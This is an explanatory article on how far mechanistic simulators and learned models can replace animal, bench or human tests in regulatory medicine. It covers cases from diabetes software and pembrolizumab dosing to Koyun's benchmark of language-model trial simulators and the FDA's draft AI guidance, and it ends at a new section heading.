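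In January 2008 the FDA accepted a type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal tests, according to *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022), a talk by one of its developers. Those tests checked whether an insulin dosing program was safe enough to try on people under supervision. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, 2009) describes the simulator's virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), its model of the errors that commercial glucose sensors make, and its model of how insulin pumps deliver the drug. The main evidence for the simulator was that it reproduced the swings in glucose that real patients have after meals.

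A large virtual population is more likely than a small group of animals to include a rare case. If one patient in 100 has an unusual metabolism that makes a program dangerous, a group of 300 virtual patients has a 95% chance of including at least one such patient. A group of eight animals would have an 8% chance, even if animals varied in the same way as people. But the virtual population can include such patients only if the modellers knew to add the unusual metabolism.

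UVA Health, the university's hospital system, reported that the FDA allowed the first human tests based on simulation alone, which cut development time from several years to six months. The team then tested a program it had designed entirely on the simulator in 20 adults in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. Overnight episodes of low blood sugar fell from 23 with the patients' usual treatment to 5 with the program, and the share of the night spent in the target range rose from 64% to 78%. Control-IQ, a later system that grew out of the Virginia work, went through a six-month randomised trial in 168 people. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

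The simulator therefore replaced a step before the human trials, but none of the trials. The consequences of a wrong decision were also limited, because the first patients were in hospital, where staff could step in if their glucose fell. This supervision mattered because the 2008 version simulated meals but represented very low blood sugar poorly. It also left out the way a real patient's response to insulin changes over the day. The developers addressed both gaps later, but the early version could not have shown that a program was safe for months of use at home.

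### Heating of implants in MRI scanners

An MRI scanner sends radio waves through the body, and metal implants can absorb energy from them. The wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart behaves like an aerial, and its tip can burn the surrounding tissue. Engineers need to know whether this could happen to any patient during a permitted scan. Looking for the worst case by scanning patients until one was hurt would be unethical, so engineers test these models on the bench, as the FDA described in its briefing.

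For a wire, they first measure how strongly the tip heats up when a radio field acts on each point *z* along its length. This gives a function *S*(*z*). They then calculate the field *E*(*z*) along the wire in computer models of whole bodies, and combine the two:

temperature rise = *A* × |∫ *S*(*z*) *E*(*z*) d*z*|²

Here *A* is a constant that the engineers also measure on the bench. The contributions from different parts of the wire can reinforce or cancel one another. Suppose each half of the wire contributes 1 unit. If the halves are in step, the total is 2 and the heating is 2², or 4. If they are exactly out of step, the total is 0 and the tip stays cool. The same wire in a field of the same strength can therefore be harmless in one patient and dangerous in another, depending on its route through the chest.

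Simulation lets engineers calculate the heating for thousands of combinations of body size, position in the scanner and route of the wire. They check a few of the routes in a tank of gel fitted with temperature probes. For simpler implants, such as screws and plates that come in dozens of sizes, a company can use simulation to find the size that heats most and then test only that one in the gel.

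Medtronic still ran a human trial of the pacemaker system that, in 2011, became the first the FDA approved for use in MRI scanners. It implanted the system in 464 people and assigned 258 of them to have a scan. None had a complication from the scan. A trial of this size could easily miss the rare combinations that the simulation covers, but it could have revealed a problem that nobody had modelled.

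### Drug interactions

Enzymes in the liver and gut break down many drugs. If a second drug blocks one of those enzymes, the level of the first can rise dangerously. Companies traditionally test for this by giving volunteers both drugs and measuring the change in the first drug's level, but a cancer drug may interact with dozens of others. Companies now often use a physiologically based pharmacokinetic model, which represents the body as a set of organs connected by blood flow, each with its own size and enzymes.

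The core of the calculation is short. Let *f* be the fraction of the drug that the enzyme removes, and *r* the fraction of the enzyme's activity that remains when the patient takes the second drug. The patient's total exposure to the first drug, meaning its concentration added up over time, is multiplied by

1 / (*fr* + 1 − *f*)

If the enzyme removes 90% of the drug, blocking it completely raises exposure tenfold. Blocking 80% of its activity raises exposure 3.6-fold, and blocking half raises it 1.8-fold. The result for complete blocking depends heavily on *f*, the fraction of the drug that the enzyme removes. If that fraction is 95% instead of 90%, the rise is twentyfold. Companies therefore usually estimate *f* from one human study with a very strong blocker, then use the model to predict the effect of weaker ones. Those predictions fall between two conditions already tested in people,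 no blocking and nearly complete blocking.

Simulation replaced some drug-interaction tests for ibrutinib, a leukaemia and lymphoma drug. In volunteers, a strong blocker of the enzyme that breaks ibrutinib down raised exposure to the drug about 24-fold. The company did not study moderate blockers before approval in 2013. Its model predicted that two of them, diltiazem and erythromycin, would raise exposure six- to ninefold in people who took ibrutinib on an empty stomach. The label told doctors to cut the daily dose from 420 or 560 mg to 140 mg when a patient needed a moderate blocker.

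In a later study, patients on ibrutinib had a threefold rise in ibrutinib exposure when they took erythromycin. The comparison may not be exact, because food changes how the body absorbs ibrutinib, but the model seems to have overestimated the interaction by a factor of two or three. The advice on the label was more accurate than the prediction. With a threefold rise, 140 mg produces the same exposure as 420 mg alone, which is 75–100% of the usual level. If doctors had divided the dose by nine, patients would have had only a third of the exposure they needed.

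### Longer gaps between cancer infusions

Nivolumab and pembrolizumab are antibodies that help the immune system attack tumours by blocking PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. Like the company in the earlier hypothetical example of a six-week schedule, both makers wanted to double the gap between infusions. Both relied mainly on modelling.

#### Nivolumab

The trials that showed nivolumab worked gave patients 3 mg per kilogram of body weight every two weeks. In March 2018 the FDA approved 480 mg every four weeks for most of the drug's uses, without any data on how well the new schedule controlled tumours. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2019) give the regulators' account in *Model-informed drug development approach supporting approval of the 4-week (Q4W) dosing schedule*. They used predictions for 4,166 patients from 21 studies, in which the average level of the drug was 5.2% higher than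 on the tested schedule and the low point before each dose was 15.6% lower.

Predicting the drug's levels in the blood was fairly easy. *A prospective cohort study on the pharmacokinetics of nivolumab* puts its half-life at about 27 days. Given that half-life, the simple equation for how a drug leaves the blood predicts that doubling both the dose and the time between doses, from 240 mg every two weeks to 480 mg every four, cuts the drug's lowest level between doses by 18%. *Assessment of nivolumab exposure and clinical safety* (Long, Tykodi and colleagues, 2018) applied the company's much more detailed model to 3,817 patients and reports a 21% drop for the same change.

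Predicting the effects was harder, but there were data from patients who had tolerated an unusually wide range of nivolumab doses, from 0.1 to 10 mg per kilogram. The new schedule raises the peak concentration of the drug by 45%, but this is still 57% lower than the peak on 10 mg per kilogram every two weeks. Severe side effects were about as likely on that dose as on 3 mg per kilogram. Slides by Schmidt that summarise the FDA's review report no link between exposure and tumour response in melanoma and kidney cancer, but a trend towards more responses at higher exposure in one type of lung cancer. The reviewers still predicted similar response rates on both schedules.

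The company also had safety data from 61 patients who had switched to the four-week schedule. Of these, 14.8% had a new side effect that doctors attributed to the drug, compared with 58–79% of patients in the four original trials. This comparison is much too favourable to the new schedule. The patients who switched had already been taking nivolumab without their disease progressing, so most people who could not tolerate it had already dropped out. Those who switched also spent an average of only two months on the new schedule. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and the follow-up short, and they list two trials then under way that included the four-week schedule.

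#### Why the FDA first refused the pembrolizumab schedule

Merck wanted to change the pembrolizumab dose from 200 mg every three weeks to 400 mg every six. Its modelling drew on data from 2,993 patients in five trials, and the European Commission approved the schedule on that evidence in March 2019. But in February 2020 Merck (2020) announced that the FDA had turned down its applications, which rested on pharmacokinetic modelling and simulation. Merck announced on 23 April that it had applied again, and the FDA (2020) approved the schedule on 28 April, more than five months ahead of its deadline.

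Merck's announcements did not explain the agency's objection, so the reasons for the change have to be inferred by comparing the two applications. The most important difference is that the second included data from patients who had taken the drug every six weeks. These patients were in KEYNOTE-555, a study in which Merck had enrolled 101 people with advanced melanoma. The FDA's approval notice cites blood levels of the drug from that study and results from the first 44 patients. Tumours shrank substantially in 39% of those 44.

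The COVID-19 pandemic had also made every hospital visit a risk for cancer patients, which Merck stressed when it reapplied. This time, the FDA granted only accelerated approval, which it can make conditional on later evidence of benefit. In its notice, the FDA cites the patient data to support the decision and does not give the pandemic as a reason, but the speed of the approval suggests that the pandemic mattered too.

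The 95% range for that response rate was 24% to 55%, so we could learn little about tumour control from these patients, as with the 60 in the imaginary small trial. Their blood levels were probably more useful, because 44 patients are enough to estimate the average level to within about 15% if levels typically vary between patients by about 50% of that average.

Merck relied on older trials to link drug levels to the effect on tumours. Patients in those trials had responded similarly to doses that differed by a factor of five or more. *An assessment of extended pembrolizumab dosing in advanced non-small-cell lung cancer* reports that, at 1 mg per kilogram every three weeks, the drug binds as much of its target as it can even at the lowest levels reached between doses, so higher doses should make little difference. Comparing doses also avoids a problem that arises when comparing patients on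 the same dose, which is that those who clear the drug quickly may be sicker.

In the full study, drug levels fell within the range the model had predicted (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2024, *Pembrolizumab 400 mg every 6 weeks as first-line therapy for advanced melanoma*). Tumours responded in 50.5% of the 101 patients (95% range 40.4% to 60.6%), and 12.9% had severe side effects that doctors attributed to the drug. But everyone received the six-week schedule, so the study could not compare it directly with the old one.

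In December 2022 the FDA made the approval a full one for solid tumours. Optum Rx's *Keytruda® (pembrolizumab)* (2022), a notice from a company that manages prescription benefits, attributes this to the same melanoma study. The FDA therefore used patients with one cancer to support the schedule in many others. An earlier paper, *Evaluation of dosing strategy for pembrolizumab for oncology indications*, gives some support for doing so, since it found that the body clears the drug at similar rates across cancer types. The FDA's list of accelerated approvals for changes in dosing still shows the six-week schedule as provisional for two lymphomas.

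#### The rule that followed

The FDA turned this experience into numerical limits in its guidance *Pharmacokinetic-Based Criteria for Supporting Alternative Dosing Regimens* (2022), which covers only antibodies that block PD-1 or its partner, PD-L1. If a new dosing schedule stays within the limits, a company can support its application with modelling alone. Otherwise, it may need more data from patients.

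The result depends on which old schedule the company compares with the new one. For nivolumab every four weeks, the figures from Long and colleagues give:

| Measure once levels have settled | FDA limit | Against 3 mg/kg every two weeks | Against 240 mg every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | At most 20% lower | 6% higher | Unchanged |
| Low point | At most 20% lower | 16% lower | 21% lower |
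| Peak | At most 25% higher, unless other evidence shows it is safe | 45% higher | 37% higher |

The low point passes against the weight-based dose and narrowly fails against the fixed dose. The result for pembrolizumab also depends on which dose is used for comparison. Cohen and colleagues report that its low point on the six-week schedule was 4% higher than on 2 mg per kilogram every three weeks, but 22% lower than on 200 mg every three weeks. The guidance deals with this by requiring companies to compare a new schedule with the one used in the trials that originally showed the drug worked. Without that requirement, a company could win approval for one small reduction after another on modelling alone. Three cuts of 20% would leave a low point about half as high as the one in the original trials.

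The limits are narrow because only small changes keep patients close to levels at which the drug has already worked, even though the model can calculate drug levels for a ten-week gap between doses as easily as for a four-week one. The guidance came after both approvals, so these two drugs roughly fitting it is not independent evidence that the limits are right.

### Matching trials whose results are known

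Researchers have also used simulation to repeat whole trials. In VICTRE, published in 2018, FDA scientists used simulation to compare ordinary mammography with digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles. A real trial had already compared the two, and the scientists wanted to know whether a simulation would have reached the same conclusion.

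The researchers generated 2,986 virtual breasts of different sizes and densities, inserted masses into some and clusters of calcium specks into others, and simulated the compression, the X-rays and the detector. A computer program then read the images in place of a radiologist. The outcome was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a random image with a lesion as more suspicious than a random image without one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect reading.

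| Change in AUC with tomosynthesis | VICTRE | Real trial |
|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 (standard error 0.008) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Calcium specks | +0.027 (0.004) | −0.047 (0.032) |

Both trials favoured tomosynthesis for masses and found a bigger advantage for masses than for calcium specks. The researchers judged the results consistent, and Uribe and colleagues cite VICTRE as a precedent for simulated trials of cancer treatments. But the trials favoured different methods for calcium specks. Their estimates differ by 0.074, with a combined standard error of 0.032, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. A regulator relying on VICTRE would have reached the right conclusion about masses but possibly the wrong one about calcium specks.

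In 2021 another team simulated a trial of flow diverters, fine mesh tubes that surgeons place in an artery to slow the blood entering an aneurysm, so that the aneurysm clots and closes. The team created 164 virtual patients by simulating each of 82 real artery shapes at both normal and high blood pressure. They counted a treatment as successful if the device cut the average speed of blood in the aneurysm by at least 35%. The simulated success rate was 82.9%, while three real trials had reported rates between about 75% and 87%.

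This agreement is weaker evidence for the simulation than it seems. The real trials measured how many aneurysms had closed, whereas the simulation measured reductions in flow and did not model the clotting that closes them. The simulated success rate therefore depends on the 35% cut-off, and a stricter one would have lowered it. With only 82 artery shapes, random variation could also move the result by about eight percentage points either way. Because the real trials' success rates differed by 12 points, a wide range of models would have matched at least one of them.

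Matching a past trial is weaker evidence than predicting a future one because the modellers know the answer while they are still making choices. Suppose a useless model has a 25% chance of landing close to the real result by luck, and a good one has a 90% chance. If the modellers publish one prediction before the trial, a match is 3.6 times as likely from the good model as from the useless one. If they can instead try five independent versions and report the best, the useless model has a 76% chance of matching at least once and the good one is almost certain to, so a match is only about 1.3 times as likely from the good model. This can happen without cheating, because teams naturally look for mistakes after a strange result and usually stop looking after an expected one.

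Uribe and colleagues want modellers to register their predictions before patients receive treatment, and to say in advance which results would make them update the model and which would mean it had failed. Some of the flow diverter team's predictions were more useful because a later trial could check them. The team's simulation suggested that the device works less well in patients with high blood pressure or with a small artery branching off the aneurysm.

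### Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19

Hydroxychloroquine is an old drug for malaria and arthritis. Early in 2020, laboratory tests showed that 0.72 micromoles per litre of it halved the new coronavirus's growth in cells. Researchers in China put this figure into a physiologically based model, similar to those that companies use for drug interactions. The model predicted that the drug's concentration in patients' lungs would be far higher than that, and the researchers recommended 800 mg on the first day and 400 mg on each of the next four. On 28 March the FDA authorised emergency use of the drug in hospitals.

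The RECOVERY trial in the United Kingdom randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of those given the drug had died, compared with 25.0% of those given usual care. The ratio of death rates was 1.09, with a 95% range of 0.97 to 1.23, so the drug is unlikely to have reduced deaths by more than about 3%. Among patients who were not on a ventilator at the start, those given the drug were more likely to die or need one. The FDA withdrew its authorisation of the drug on 15 June 2020, shortly after the trial announced its result.

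Decades of data existed on how the body handles hydroxychloroquine, and predictions of its level in the blood were probably good enough. The first mistake was to compare the predicted concentration inside a patient's lung cells with the laboratory figure of 0.72, which referred to the fluid around the cells. Cells soak up this drug, so the concentration inside the laboratory cells was much higher. If cells concentrate it 200-fold, 0.72 in the laboratory fluid means 144 inside the cells, and 0.25 in the fluid around a patient's lung cells means 50 inside them. Dividing 50 by 0.72 suggests that the patient has 69 times as much drug as needed, but the correct comparison is with 144, which shows that the patient has about a third of what is needed.

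RECOVERY's investigators also used modelling to choose a dose, but they chose a much higher one, 2,000 mg within the first 12 hours. The drug still did not help, so a low dose cannot be the whole explanation. A more basic problem was that the early laboratory tests used monkey kidney cells, which the virus enters by a route that hydroxychloroquine blocks. Calculations of drug levels could not have revealed that the virus can enter human airway cells by another route, which the drug does not block.

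The model was therefore reasonably credible for predicting drug levels, but doctors relied on it to decide whether to treat patients, which is a different context of use. Its influence was high because there was almost no other evidence. The consequence was also high, since thousands of patients took a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

### A simple nozzle that experts could not simulate

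Known physics does not guarantee a good prediction either. For a study published in 2012, the FDA asked engineers around the world to simulate flow through a simplified medical device, a short tube that narrows and then suddenly widens. Blood pumps and dialysis equipment contain similar shapes, and turbulence there can damage blood cells. Three laboratories measured the real flow, and 28 groups sent in predictions without seeing the measurements.

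Every group knew the shape of the tube, the fluid and the equations, which are more than a century old, but their predictions differed widely from one another and from the measurements, especially beyond the point where the tube widens and the jet of fluid breaks up. Solving the equations exactly for turbulent flow takes enormous computing power, so engineers use approximations, and the groups had chosen different ones. A regulator who received only one group's simulation would not have known that the others disagreed. The comparison put no patient at risk, and it showed which part of the calculation needed bench tests.

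### What the successful cases share

The successful replacements differ in their subject and their mathematics, but all had real-world data on both sides of the new prediction or very close to it:

| Case | What the model had to predict | Data near the new use | Later human test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin software | Glucose over hours | Real patients' glucose after meals | Trials in hospital, then at home |
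| MRI heating | Temperature at the implant | Gel tests of the same implant | A trial for the first approved pacemaker |
| Ibrutinib interactions | Exposure with a moderate blocker | Exposure with none and with a strong one | A study with erythromycin |
| Nivolumab every four weeks | Levels and their effects | Trials at lower and higher doses | Trials that included the new schedule |
| Pembrolizumab every six weeks | Levels and their effects | Trials at lower and higher doses | KEYNOTE-555 |
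| Hydroxychloroquine | Whether levels in the lung would stop the virus | None on COVID-19 patients | RECOVERY, which found no benefit |

The mechanism also had to be known at every step from the change to the outcome. For a heated wire, there are only two steps, from radio waves to current and from current to heat. The cancer antibodies involve more steps, but earlier trials had tested the last part, from drug level to tumour response, by giving patients very different doses. For hydroxychloroquine, nobody had tested the last part in people.

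This favours AI proposals that make small changes to well-studied treatments. An AI system that suggests a new dosing interval for a well-studied antibody can draw on data from thousands of patients who had slightly higher or lower levels of the same drug. A system that designs a new molecule has no such data, however good its simulator is, and its proposal is more like hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 than nivolumab every four weeks.

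The record probably makes simulation look better than it is. Companies have little reason to publish models that gave wrong answers early in development, so nobody knows how many failed for each one that succeeded. The human trials that followed were also often too small to catch a moderate error. If the six-week schedule of pembrolizumab lowered the response rate from 50% to 45%, a trial would need about 1,560 patients on each schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. KEYNOTE-555 had 101 patients, all on the six-week schedule.

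## Can a simulator learned from data predict what a treatment does?

On present evidence, a simulator learned from data can predict what a treatment does only to a small extent. Most of the models that have successfully replaced a test were mechanistic, with equations for how a change in the dose or the device alters the result. A learned simulator has to learn that relationship from data on past patients, trials or experiments, and it can predict their outcomes well without learning it.

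### How accurate predictions can hide wrong effects

The hospital model that predicted 70% survival on six-weekly dosing was wrong because frailty was a confounder, affecting both the dosing schedule and survival. More records would not have helped, because with 200,000 patients instead of 200 the model would predict the same 70% and 53% with narrower margins of error. Recording frailty would help, because the model could then compare robust patients with other robust patients, but doctors also act on things that nobody records.

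Randomised trials avoid this problem, but a model trained on their results can still appear accurate while ignoring which drug was given. Suppose half of all trials concern a disease for which drugs raise the share of patients who improve by 30 percentage points on average, and half concern a disease for which they raise it by 5. The effects of drugs for the same disease have a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that always predicts 30 for the first disease and 5 for the second would predict a 30-point benefit from a sugar pill given for the first disease. Yet its squared error across the trials would be 86% lower than that of a model that always predicts the overall average.

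Even without confounding or shortcuts, a learned model has no data on a treatment that nobody has tried. If the longest gap between doses in the data is three weeks, its prediction for a six-week gap depends on the type of model rather than on evidence. A decision tree, for example, predicts the same result for six weeks as for three.

These weaknesses matter most for healthcare world models, which learn from medical records or trials and simulate how patients would fare under different treatments. A 2025 survey by Qazi and colleagues ranked such models on four levels: forecasting, forecasting after a given action, comparing alternative treatments, and planning. Most models built on health records were on the lowest level. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) points out that the survey assigned these levels by reading papers, and proposes measuring them instead.

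### A test that hides the treatment

Koyun built a benchmark of 9,996 comparisons from the results of 7,207 completed Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. Each comparison is the treated group's result minus the comparison group's on the trial's main measure, such as the share of patients in remission. Results posted before 2023 are for training, and later ones are for testing.

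Each simulator comes in two versions. The full version receives the trial's registered details, including the treatment. The blind version receives the disease, the outcome measure, the eligibility rules, the design, and whether the comparison is with a placebo or another treatment, but no field that identifies the treatment. Koyun then calculates:

interventional skill = 1 − MSE(full) / MSE(blind)

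MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual effects. A score of 0 means the treatment information made no difference, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. Even a perfect simulator could not reach 1, because chance affects every trial's result. Koyun puts the highest attainable score at 0.82 to 0.87, depending on the simulator.

One of the simulators combines many small decision trees and learns only from the registry. The other three are language models that read a description of the trial: Claude Sonnet 5, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download. The table shows how they did on 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes. The middle columns show how much each simulator reduced squared error, as a share of the error from always predicting the average effect in the training trials.

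| Simulator | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry-trained | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

For example, Claude Sonnet 5 left 53.8% of the error when the treatment was hidden and 43.0% when it was shown, so its score is 1 − 43.0/53.8, or 0.20. Someone who saw only the "treatment shown" column would conclude that all four simulators predict treatment effects.

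The registry-trained simulator predicted better without information about the treatment. Koyun attributes most of the negative score to the program compressing text about the treatment and the outcome together. Other designs scored between −0.05 and 0, so the simulator probably has no skill at predicting drug effects, rather than a tendency to get them wrong. Earlier trials of the same drug didn't help either, as the score was −0.23 on the 286 comparisons whose treatment appeared in the training data.

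Claude Sonnet 5 had some skill, but it kept about four-fifths of its accuracy when Koyun hid the treatment. Koyun suggests that the skill came from pharmacology in the model's training data, which seems plausible, because a registry lists the drugs that companies tested but contains little about how they work. The most capable of these three language models did best, so the newer, more capable ones that already exist may well score higher.

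The scores also depend on careful data preparation. An audit of 100 comparisons in an early version of the benchmark found that only 76 validly paired a treatment group with a comparison group. Some of the others compared two doses of the same drug. After Koyun repaired the pairing rules, the number of valid pairs rose to 96, and Claude Sonnet 5's score on one set of prompts fell from 0.39 to 0.27. Those prompts included descriptions written when the results were posted, which sometimes hinted at the outcome. The scores in the table come from prompts without these descriptions.

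### Using the treatment or remembering the result

Koyun tested whether the models' predictions depend on which group gets the treatment by swapping the two groups in each description. A model that predicted a drug would beat a placebo by 20 points should, after the swap, predict a difference of −20. Claude Sonnet 5's prediction changed sign in 86% of the 742 comparisons for which it had originally predicted a non-trivial effect. The registry-trained simulator's prediction changed sign in only 7%, because its method largely ignores word order.

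Koyun also replaced the real treatment with an irrelevant drug. Trials on the heart and metabolism used loratadine, a hay fever drug, and the others used ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was 87% higher with the wrong drug than with no drug. The predicted effects shrank, as Koyun had forecast before the test, but the results did not meet one of the criteria set in advance.

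A model that had memorised published results could pass both of these tests. It might reproduce a drug's 20-point advantage over a placebo, reverse the sign when the groups were swapped, and give a wrong prediction when the drug's name changed. The only way to rule out memorisation is to use trials whose results came out after the model's training data ended. The test set had no such trials for Claude Sonnet 5, whose training data run to January 2026.

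Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023. On the 217 comparisons from 152 later trials, it scored 0.01, with a 95% range of −0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.10 on the rest. This looks like memorisation, but the difference of 0.09 could easily be chance, since its range runs from a drop of 0.24 to a rise of 0.06. The problem will be worse with newer models because their training data include more results. The cleanest solution is to record their predictions for trials that are still running.

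Another bias works in the opposite direction, because the blind version often contains strong clues to the missing treatment. If a trial recruits people with ulcerative colitis who have never taken an antibody drug, and measures remission, the treatment is probably one of a few advanced drugs. From the blind descriptions, Claude Haiku 4.5 named the right class of drug 45% of the time and the exact drug 21% of the time, compared with about 2% and 1% by chance. The blind version can therefore predict part of the treatment's effect, and the score counts only what the full version adds.

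For this reason Koyun calls interventional skill a conservative lower bound on what the treatment information contributes. Memorised results would raise the score, so the score is not a lower bound on how well a model can predict the effects of new drugs. Koyun also says a positive score is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a simulator about treatments.

The language models were overconfident too. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a 90% range with each prediction, but only 70% of those ranges contained the real result. Conformal intervals for the registry-trained simulator were better calibrated, but their average width was 60 percentage points, too wide to help anyone choose between treatments.

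### Predicting how cells respond

Experiments on cells offer a cleaner test because scientists choose which gene to suppress or which drug to add, which largely removes the confounding found in hospital records. They can also run thousands of these experiments. "Virtual cell" models learn from the resulting data to predict how an intervention will change the activity of thousands of genes.

A simple baseline for such a model is the average response to all the changes in the training data. This average is the same whichever gene a scientist suppresses, so it serves a similar purpose to Koyun's blind version. A model that predicts no better than the average has gained nothing from information about the gene.

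#### Simple baselines in 2025

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep learning models with baselines of this kind. In one test, the models learned from experiments that boosted 100 single genes and 62 pairs of genes, then predicted the results of boosting 62 other pairs. All seven did worse than a baseline that added up the effects of the two single genes. None was better at finding pairs with a surprising joint effect than a baseline that always predicted no change.

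For single genes missing from the training data, no deep learning model consistently beat simply predicting the average. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on experiments with the same kind of intervention in another type of cell. Training on data from millions of undisturbed cells helped much less. This would make sense if predicting effects requires data on interventions, not just more data.

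Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline outperformed deep learning models. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all models in its public competition did worse than the baseline on average error across genes, although they had improved at telling the effects of different genes apart. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics.

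*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, however, attributes the negative findings largely to poor measures of accuracy. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* supports a middle position. Across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the individual predictions, while other effects remained unexplained. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases.

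#### Results from late 2026

The baselines were still hard to beat in November 2026. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), the average response had a correlation of 0.27 with the measured changes, while the best deep learning variant reached 0.21. When the researchers used the true answer, which a real predictor wouldn't have, to pick out the most similar experiments in the training data, the correlation rose to 0.59. The data therefore contained helpful precedents that the models failed to identify.

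*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) similarly finds that another family of models predicts well when the true response resembles one in the training data, and poorly otherwise. Researchers can estimate this resemblance before running an experiment by measuring how far the predicted response is from the nearest known one.

Teams in the second Virtual Cell Challenge had to predict the effects of suppressing 300 genes in three cell types, without data from such experiments in those cells. The leading teams started with responses that scientists had measured in other cells and adjusted them. Public data already included such measurements for at least 277 of the 300 genes, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results.

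The models adjusted their predictions too little from one type of cell to another. In a preliminary round, the top ten models' predictions for the same gene in different cells had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured similarity was 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. Suppressing a gene typically altered the activity of 22 to 44 others, but the winning model's median prediction was about 500. A company using these models to look for side effects would get far too many false alarms and could miss effects specific to one tissue.

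*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that predicted responses clearly better than the average did. CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal across 32 tests, compared with 33% for the average and 31% for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage. It learns how each response differs from the average, so it can't do well in training by reproducing the average.

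Wang and colleagues also used the model to choose changes that were absent from its training data, then tested them in the laboratory. Some of the chosen compounds made thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells attack, and the immune cells killed more of the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. CellGemma therefore helps scientists choose better experiments, but it can't yet replace those experiments because it still misses half of the achievable signal. Predicting the effect on a whole patient would be even harder.

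### Would the FDA's AI draft catch this?

In its 2025 draft guidance on AI, the FDA asks for data that are "fit for use", meaning relevant to the question, accurate, complete and traceable. It also asks sponsors to keep the test data separate, for example by taking them from another health system, and to distinguish the data used to train a model from the data used to choose between versions of it. Sponsors should also explain any overlap and whether the test data match the conditions of use.

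The draft's suggested measures include sensitivity (the share of true cases a model detects) and the area under the curve. Sponsors should report a confidence interval with each. These measures suit the draft's example of deciding who can skip hospital monitoring, where everyone takes the same drug.

The checks on the draft's list are much less suitable for a claim about what a treatment does. The hospital model could pass a test at a second hospital if the doctors there also relaxed the schedule for patients who were doing well. The registry-trained simulator would also look respectable, since it removed 21% of the error on more recent trials outside its training data. The list doesn't include a comparison with a simple baseline or with a version of the model that has the treatment hidden.

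However, the list is not meant to be exhaustive, and the draft asks sponsors to justify their evaluation method for the context of use, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for both comparisons. Koyun points out that the blind version requires only a second training run or a second prompt.

Memorisation would be harder to detect. Under the draft, sponsors should identify the data behind any pre-trained model they use, but a sponsor that relies on a commercial language model may be unable to find out everything the model was trained on. A test on trials that finished after the model was trained would be more convincing evidence against memorisation than a list of sources.

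### Learned copies of mechanistic models

Modellers also use surrogates, or emulators, which are fast models trained to reproduce a mechanistic model's simulations. Those simulations can include treatments that nobody has tried, and the modeller can assign treatments to virtual patients regardless of frailty. This removes the confounding and fills the gap in the data, provided that the mechanistic model is right.

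The error of a copy has two parts:

copy − reality = (copy − mechanistic model) + (mechanistic model − reality)

Modellers can measure the first part without any patients by running the copy and the original on new cases. They need to do so over the whole range of intended use. Take the cancer drug with a half-life of three weeks, and suppose the dose increases in proportion to the gap between doses. For a gap of *n* weeks, the mechanistic model gives a low point of

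*T* = (*n*/3) / (2^(*n*/3) − 1)

Suppose a very simple copy learns only from gaps of three to six weeks and fits a straight line:

| Weeks between doses | Mechanistic model | Learned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.16 | −0.33 |

Within the training range, the copy is accurate to within 2%. But at 15 weeks it predicts a negative amount of drug in the blood, which is impossible. The original's equation rules out negative values, but a copy doesn't automatically have such limits. Modellers can build some of them in, or run simulations at longer gaps and retrain the copy.

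The copy does inherit the second part of the error. Of the two tumour models that fitted the old trial equally well, one predicted 80% tumour control on the six-week schedule and the other predicted 70%. A copy of the first will predict about 80%, even if the truth is 70%. Training the copy on a million more simulations would bring its prediction closer to 80%, and a conformal interval based on those simulations would measure only how closely the copy matches the original.

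The same applies when a mechanistic simulator contains a learned part, such as a curve relating drug levels to survival. If the patients with low levels were also sicker, the curve will exaggerate the benefit of a higher level, however accurately the rest of the simulator calculates that level. So validation against patients has to cover the learned part. If a fast copy of the simulator chose the schedule, checking that schedule in the original simulator removes only the error introduced by copying, and any bias in the learned part remains.

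## Can simulated patients replace a control group?

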